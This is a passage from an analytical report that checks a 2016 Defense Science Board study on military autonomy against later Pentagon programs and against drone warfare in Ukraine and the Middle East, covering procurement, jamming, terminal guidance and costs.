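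An Air Force pod called Agile Condor was closer to the Board's design because it processed the data aboard the aircraft. It flew on a Reaper drone in 2020, but the Air Force was already developing it when the study came out.

The Navy's Orca, a robot submarine built by Boeing, closely resembles the large vehicle in the Board's minefield experiment, and its first job is to lay mines. But the Navy traces the requirement to an urgent request from commanders in 2015, so the Board may have been describing a need the Navy already recognized. The Board wanted to lease a commercial submarine for its $60 million experiment, which would start with robot boats on the surface and continue only if they worked. The Navy instead ordered five Orcas in 2019 for $274 million and expected all of them by the end of 2022. In September 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for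 Congress, found the project at least three years late and $242 million, or 64 percent, over its original cost estimate. Boeing delivered the first test vehicle in December 2023.

The Board had warned that existing commercial submarines were generally too slow to chase a ship and might carry too little explosive to sink one. It also thought a minefield that closed its own gaps would be hard to build if the mines had to stay hidden and could barely communicate. Before the Navy committed to a fleet, an inexpensive trial would have been a sensible way to find out whether these problems could be solved.

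The Pentagon's work on swarms also departed from the Board's plan. In October 2016, three Navy fighters released 103 tiny drones called Perdix, which flew in formation and made decisions as a group. DARPA then ran its OFFSET program, which aimed to let infantry use up to 250 air and ground robots in a city. The program's field experiments ended in 2021 at Fort Campbell, on the Kentucky-Tennessee border.

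Like the Board's proposal, OFFSET included repeated trials and outside developers, but it built a different kind of swarm. The Board had observed that most Pentagon projects combined several types of machine, complex reasoning and constant communication, which made the work harder. It wanted swarms more like ant colonies, with identical machines that needed only a "go" command. OFFSET mixed different robots and gave their human operators elaborate controls, including virtual reality. It also had no annual contest between attackers and defenders, which was the main point of the Board's "swarm games".

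An Air Force software unit called Kessel Run did work that loosely resembles the Board's contest to produce an air attack plan in one hour. It built new planning tools for the air operations center in Qatar, which began using them to prepare its daily orders in 2021. The tools replaced some of the manual work that the Board had complained about. Kessel Run improved its software through frequent releases, whereas the Board wanted rival teams to compete to meet a fixed time limit. The Board had also cautioned that better software would not be enough unless the Air Force changed its staffing and procedures.

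### Defending against autonomous systems

The Board proposed a permanent counter-autonomy community of specialists in hacking, electronic warfare and directed energy, who would build copies of enemy systems and practice defeating them. They might deceive a machine that followed rules, overload the processors in a swarm or disrupt the supply of parts. The Board compared the danger with cyberwarfare, where the United States had concentrated on attack and was by then paying heavily to patch its own systems.

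A later Defense Science Board task force studied counter-autonomy and released a summary in September 2020. The Board's return to the subject suggests that the "immediate action" it had called for in 2016 had not gone far enough.

The Pentagon did more about small drones, mainly because they were attacking its troops. It gave the Army responsibility for a joint counter-drone office, which opened in 2020. In September 2024 Secretary Lloyd Austin made protecting bases from small drones the second phase of Replicator and aimed to field defenses within two years of receiving the money. In August 2025 Hegseth replaced the joint office with Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which reports to the deputy secretary and can buy equipment itself. The task force is much more like the roadside-bomb organization that the Board had declined to copy. Its task is narrower than counter-autonomy, because many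 of the drones it must stop have human pilots, and shooting a drone down does not require defeating its software.

### Replicator and the turn to mass purchase

Replicator was the largest test of whether the Pentagon could field autonomous systems quickly. Hicks announced it in August 2023, promising "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She said it was meant to counter China's advantage in numbers. Drones in Ukraine had shown what cheap systems could do. The budget was about $500 million in each of 2024 and 2025, and the first purchases included Switchblade 600 attack drones and small robot boats.

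By the deadline in August 2025, the services had received hundreds of systems, not thousands. Replicator did get money and senior attention to existing products faster than normal procurement would have. But some of the systems were unfinished or too expensive to buy in large numbers, and developing software to control many different drones together proved difficult. These are the problems the Board had in mind when it ranked changes in engineering, testing and procurement above any single program. The Pentagon moved the remaining work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command.

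Hegseth had meanwhile changed the way the services buy small drones. In July 2025 he told them to treat the drones as consumable supplies, like ammunition, and let lower-ranking commanders buy them. That December the Pentagon set out a $1 billion Drone Dominance Program with four rounds of purchases. It planned to buy 30,000 drones from 12 companies at about $5,000 each in the first round, and 150,000 from five companies at about $2,300 each in the last. Before each round, troops would fly the competing models, and the Pentagon would use the results to choose which companies received orders.

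The new program's repeated contests, which are open to small companies and involve soldiers, are close to what the Board proposed for its stretch problems. The Board wanted swarms that could overwhelm an enemy by numbers and operate on their own once launched, but the Pentagon began by buying one-way attack drones that a soldier flies one at a time.

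## Did war develop as the study expected?

The Defense Science Board described future enemies without saying which war it had in mind. Its two examples of the threat were a $400 quadcopter from the shopping website Alibaba and the Haiyan, a Chinese robot submarine that could stay at sea for 30 days. Six of the Board's expectations are specific enough to compare with events in Ukraine and the Middle East.

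| What the Board expected | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Enemies will inevitably use autonomy, because the technology is on sale worldwide | Rivals do without it, or export controls keep it from them |
| Many enemies will accept looser rules on lethal autonomy | Rivals keep people in charge of attacks as strictly as the United States and its partners do |
| Large numbers of cheap vehicles can overwhelm sensors and exhaust interceptors | Defenders stop mass attacks at a cost they can sustain |
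| Jamming will make autonomy more valuable | Forces get around jamming just as well by other means |
| The best answer to a massive swarm may be another swarm | Other defenses work better |
| Without trust, militaries will adopt autonomy only in extreme cases | Armies rely widely on autonomous systems they do not trust |

The war in Ukraine is the best test, because both sides use drones there in enormous numbers. Most of those drones are not autonomous by the Board's definition. A soldier makes the decisions for an FPV drone, and a long-range drone that follows a programmed route is only automated. Terminal guidance software, which steers a drone over the last stretch to a target the pilot has picked, is harder to classify. It controls only the path to the target, so it is at most a limited form of autonomy.

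### How many drones, and how many with any autonomy

In 2022, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year. For 2026, Ukraine set aside about €30 billion to buy 9 million drones (Kryzhanivska 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*), an average of about €3,300 each.

The harm they do is harder to measure. A common claim is that drones cause 60 to 70 percent of battlefield casualties. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025), a former Slovak officer who served for six months on a Ukrainian FPV team, thought this was probably about right but pointed out that it does not separate FPVs from other drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* cites a figure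 from one medical facility near Pokrovsk, where FPV attacks along highways caused 70 percent of injuries. Small Wars Journal (2026) cites a Ukrainian estimate that drones contribute to up to 80 percent of Russian targets hit, including strikes where a drone only helped.

At first almost none of these drones could steer themselves. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. These figures come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that the Ukrainian military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025).

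It is unclear whether Ukraine reached that share, but terminal guidance did spread. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* calls it fairly standard on FPVs. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates its large-scale use on FPVs to 2025. Fixed-wing drones followed in 2026, attacking supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.

### Access and restraint

The Board was right that enemies would be able to get the technology. Suppliers could make it harder to get, but neither Russia nor Ukraine had to do without it. *Russia's new mini cruise missile is packed with American technology* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence found 93 foreign parts, 52 of them American, in Russia's new Geran-5, a small jet-powered cruise missile, after more than four years of wartime sanctions. Small Wars Journal's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem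 for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) describes how Russia takes whatever AI tools are available, tries them in combat and expands the ones that work. CSIS found that Ukrainian engineers also build on free software and existing vision models, although China has banned the sale of key drone parts to Ukraine.

Foreign parts do not prove autonomy, since a missile needs chips just to navigate. The evidence for autonomy is more recent. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that in May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on targets its operators have chosen. On 2 December 2026 Russia struck Kyiv with drones that used an autonomous guidance system. Kryzhanivska adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, though it is unclear whether the drones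 used against Kyiv did so.

Designs of that kind support the Board's warning about looser rules. When the study came out, The Fiscal Times' *Pentagon Scientists Worry the US Is Losing the Artificial Intelligence Arms Race* supported the same warning by citing Russia's boast that it had tested lethal robots as guards for missile sites and Russia's plans for a crewless tank. Neither the robots nor the tank became important in Ukraine.

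Ukraine, which the United States has armed, has moved in the same direction as Russia. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Ukrainian forces used that many Hornet attack drones in three months of 2026, and describes an optical system that can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. A person may still approve the attack, since StrategyPage's *AI Drones At War In Ukraine* (2026) reports that operators of Ukrainian AI drones confirm which targets are real. The Kyiv Independent saw no chance that Ukraine would soon let its deep-strike drones choose targets, because those drones spend so long over Russian cities. It also reports that small drones cannot carry enough computing power for such decisions, so technical limits may explain some of the restraint on both sides.

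The clearest departure from the restraint the study expected involved drones with human pilots. In May 2025 a United Nations commission found that Russian drone operators, who could see their victims on camera, had hunted civilians in the Kherson region for months, and that the killings were crimes against humanity.

### Mass attacks and the answer to them

As an example of its massive swarm, the Board described an attack on a forward refueling point. Many small aircraft with crude aiming would scatter over the area, relying on their numbers to hit exposed fuel and ammunition, and the defenders would run out of shots.

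Russia's raids with Iranian-designed Shahed drones, which it now builds under the name Geran, look much like this on a larger scale. In one night in September 2025, Russia launched more than 800 drones and decoys. Kryzhanivska reports that Ukraine was sending over 300 long-range drones a day into Russia by August 2026, and that President Zelensky wanted 1,000.

A Geran drone flying a programmed route is automated. By the same test, so is the rule-following swarm that the Board called autonomous. If that swarm counts as autonomous, a salvo of Gerans comes close, since the only clear difference is that some of the swarm's machines would react to their neighbors. However these machines are classified, the Board's successful forecast was about how many would be used.

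Mass attacks have strained defenses without making them useless. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said in December 2026 that his forces were shooting down 80 percent of Russia's jet-powered drones, but called the remaining 20 percent "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). Russia had sent 96 strike drones on 28 August, about 67 of them jet-powered. At Drapatyi's rate, about 13 of the jet-powered drones would have got through.

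Drone attacks also become less effective as defenders adapt. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* describes a long, steep decline in the effectiveness of a Ukrainian long-range drone that had surprised Russian air defenses in late 2024. In April 2024, Iran launched about 170 drones, along with missiles, at Israel, which said that none of the drones reached its territory. The drones were slow, so Israel and its partners had hours to shoot them down. Cheap drones do more damage when the attacker can repeat the raid night after night. Expensive drones fared worse in Ukraine, where large strike drones such as the Turkish Bayraktar were the first weapons to fail against dense air defenses, according to Meduza (2025).

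US forces have suffered from much smaller attacks. On 28 January 2024, an Iran-backed militia hit the sleeping quarters at Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, with a single Iranian-designed drone, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 40. By then, Iran-backed militias had attacked American troops in the region more than 150 times in about three months. The Board was right that US troops would face cheap unmanned weapons, but the Tower 22 attack did not rely on overwhelming the defenders, and there is no public evidence that the drone chose its own target. In March 2026, an FPV drone attacked the American Victory Base in Iraq, according to a press report cited in the Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War*.

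The Board thought defenders might need their own swarm, at least as agile as the attackers, to intercept them. Ukraine did turn to interceptor drones, which cost a few thousand dollars each, compared with about $4 million for a Patriot missile. *Ukraine blinds Russian target seekers with drone-on-drone combat* (Borsari, 2024) describes FPV pilots hunting Russian reconnaissance drones. The Russians added rear-facing cameras so their pilots could dodge, and the Ukrainians began sending interceptors in pairs and attacking from below.

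These were duels between pilots. In 2026 Ukrainian manufacturers were adding terminal guidance to interceptors. On one model, the operator confirms a target up to 2 km away and presses a button, but each target still requires one operator. Real swarms, whose members communicate and adapt together, had not progressed beyond small experiments when CSIS studied them in early 2025. Ukraine also uses helicopters, jammers and a laser against Russian drones. The Board was right that stopping cheap aircraft would take other cheap aircraft, but it is still unclear whether swarming would make them more effective.

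### Jamming and trust

Jamming is the strongest argument for autonomy. According to statistics Jajcay kept on his team's sorties in 2024 and 2025, the drone hit the intended target and exploded in 43 percent of them. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent. Ukrainian jamming that nobody had warned the team about accounted for another 3 percent, and interference from other drones for at least 3 percent more. The success rate fell to between 20 and 30 percent when Jajcay included missions the team had to refuse.

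CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises drones' hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. A manufacturer told the Kyiv Independent that its $70 guidance module raised the rate from 20 to 80 percent in early results from one brigade. Both figures rely at least partly on people who sell drones.

Jajcay's counts provide a rough check on the claimed results. If guidance had saved every sortie lost to enemy jamming, and every one of those had hit, his team's rate would have been 74 percent, less than double the actual rate. The claimed results are therefore possible, but close to the most that guidance could achieve for a team like his. Terminal guidance does not help a drone that loses its radio link before the pilot has picked a target.

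The Board gave less thought to better remote control. The Ukrainian and Russian armies now fly drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which jammers cannot block. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* (2026) puts these at 32 percent of Ukraine's drones and 24 percent of Russia's, but does not explain how it got the figures. Jajcay reports that 10 km of cable doubled a drone's price and could snag on obstacles. Some pilots land these drones beside a road and wait hours for a vehicle. The Board had imagined quadcopters that would wait in a similar way, but they would have attacked radio transmitters without a pilot.

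A force can also lose a link because of its supplier's decisions. In November 2026, speed restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service, disrupted Ukrainian crews who were intercepting drones. After three days, every mission that used the service had reportedly failed, according to Kryzhanivska. Onboard guidance would protect a force from such restrictions as well as from enemy jamming.

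The Board's forecast about trust is harder to test. Hitting a target under heavy jamming may count as one of the forecast's extreme cases, but jamming is constant in Ukraine, so that exception would cover a large part of the war.

The tasks armies delegate do suggest that trust is still a limit. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a Ukrainian National Guard programmer described the current state as "task-level autonomy", meaning functions such as tracking and terminal guidance. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the software could tell a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one or even a soldier from a civilian. Ukrainian forces mostly get around this by having a person choose the target.

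Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in as little as 30 minutes. They also build trust more through results in combat than through the simulations and red teams that the Board proposed. Russia may be doing something similar. Its drones work better at night, but it has recently sent dozens of jet-powered ones in daylight, and analysts cited by Kryzhanivska think it did so to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks.

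### The infantry aircraft and the $400 quadcopter

The Board's pilot project for ground troops called for a team of at least ten aircraft of different kinds. In the full concept, 10 to 40 medium-sized aircraft would fly from a central base or ship and stay over a large area. Soldiers would ask for help by voice or through an app, and the aircraft would divide the work among themselves. The production model had to fly for at least 12 hours, reach 100 knots and carry 2 kg.

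The Alibaba quadcopter appears in a different chapter, as an example of what enemies could buy. The product page's web address, given in a footnote, describes it as an FPV quadcopter.

| | Board's aircraft for infantry | Board's example of a threat | FPV drone in Jajcay's team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | At least 2 kg | 1 kg | Up to 1.5 kg |
| Time | At least 12 hours in the air | 18 minutes in the air | About 15 minutes from request to strike |
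| Price | None given | $400 | About $500 per sortie |
| Control | Software, on a soldier's request | Autonomous flight control | Pilot wearing goggles |

The quadcopter is much closer to what front-line units came to use. It even had satellite navigation and a thermal sensor, while the FPVs in Jajcay's team had no satellite navigation or compass, and few could see at night. The Board had imagined the enemy using the cheap quadcopter and planned something far more elaborate for the Marines.

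Aircraft like the elaborate one do fly in Ukraine. The American V-BAT can stay up for 13 hours, but it is a reconnaissance drone that costs a million dollars. The Hornet, the most autonomous weapon that Ukraine is known to use in large numbers, would not meet the specification, but it flies one way to its target and so does not need to circle for 12 hours. StrategyPage gives it a 5 kg payload, a cruising speed of 99 km per hour (about 53 knots) and a range of 150 km, which it would cover in about an hour and a half.

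The Board was right about the need for its pilot project. It saw that a patrol under fire could not wait for headquarters to send a large drone, and that launching the small Raven drone took two soldiers away from the fight. It wanted modular aircraft that could scout, jam, relay signals and strike. CSIS found that Ukrainian units now adapt the same basic FPV airframe for reconnaissance, bombing, relaying signals or one-way attack.

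The Board misjudged how the manpower problem would be solved. It assumed that small units could not spare anyone to fly drones, so the aircraft would have to operate autonomously. Ukraine instead created dedicated drone teams, with a navigator to guide the pilot, and accepted that they needed more people and training.

The aircraft in the Board's study could do most jobs without a radio link but needed one to use lethal force, so in a jammed area, strikes would have been the first missions to fail. Terminal guidance avoids this problem because the pilot chooses the target before the link breaks.

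Jajcay doubts that small units should rely on FPV drones. Most of his team's sorties hit targets that another weapon had already struck, and a mortar could usually have done the job faster for less than $100 a shell. He would buy better, more expensive attack drones for the few strikes that need precision. Small Wars Journal reports that the US Marines have bought such drones.

### Autonomy or numbers?

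Besides the spread of cheap drones, several developments in Ukraine support the case that the Board was right. Both armies answered jamming partly with software, as the Board expected, and both are now racing to make their weapons more autonomous. The Board also imagined small machines that would hide in enemy territory as a "sleeper presence". In June 2025 Ukraine's security service hid 117 drones in trucks, had them driven close to Russian air bases and launched them at parked bombers.

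But each of those 117 drones had its own pilot. Human pilots also remotely steered every machine in a December 2024 attack near Lyptsi, which CSIS describes as Ukraine's first fully unmanned operation. Dozens of ground robots and FPV drones attacked Russian positions there without any infantry. Even the 10,000 Hornets are less than half a percent of the drones that Ukraine planned to buy in an average quarter of 2026.

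Drones had already transformed the war by 2024, when only about one in 200 of those that Ukraine built had AI guidance. Autonomy cannot explain a change that came before it was common, so mass production and remote control are the more likely causes.

Autonomy has since made mass-produced drones more effective. At $500 a sortie and a 20 percent hit rate, each hit costs $2,500. Adding a $70 module would cut that to about $710 if it achieved the 80 percent hit rate its manufacturer claims. If the hit rate rose only from Jajcay's 43 percent to the 74 percent ceiling, the cost per hit would fall from about $1,160 to $770, still a saving of several times the module's price.
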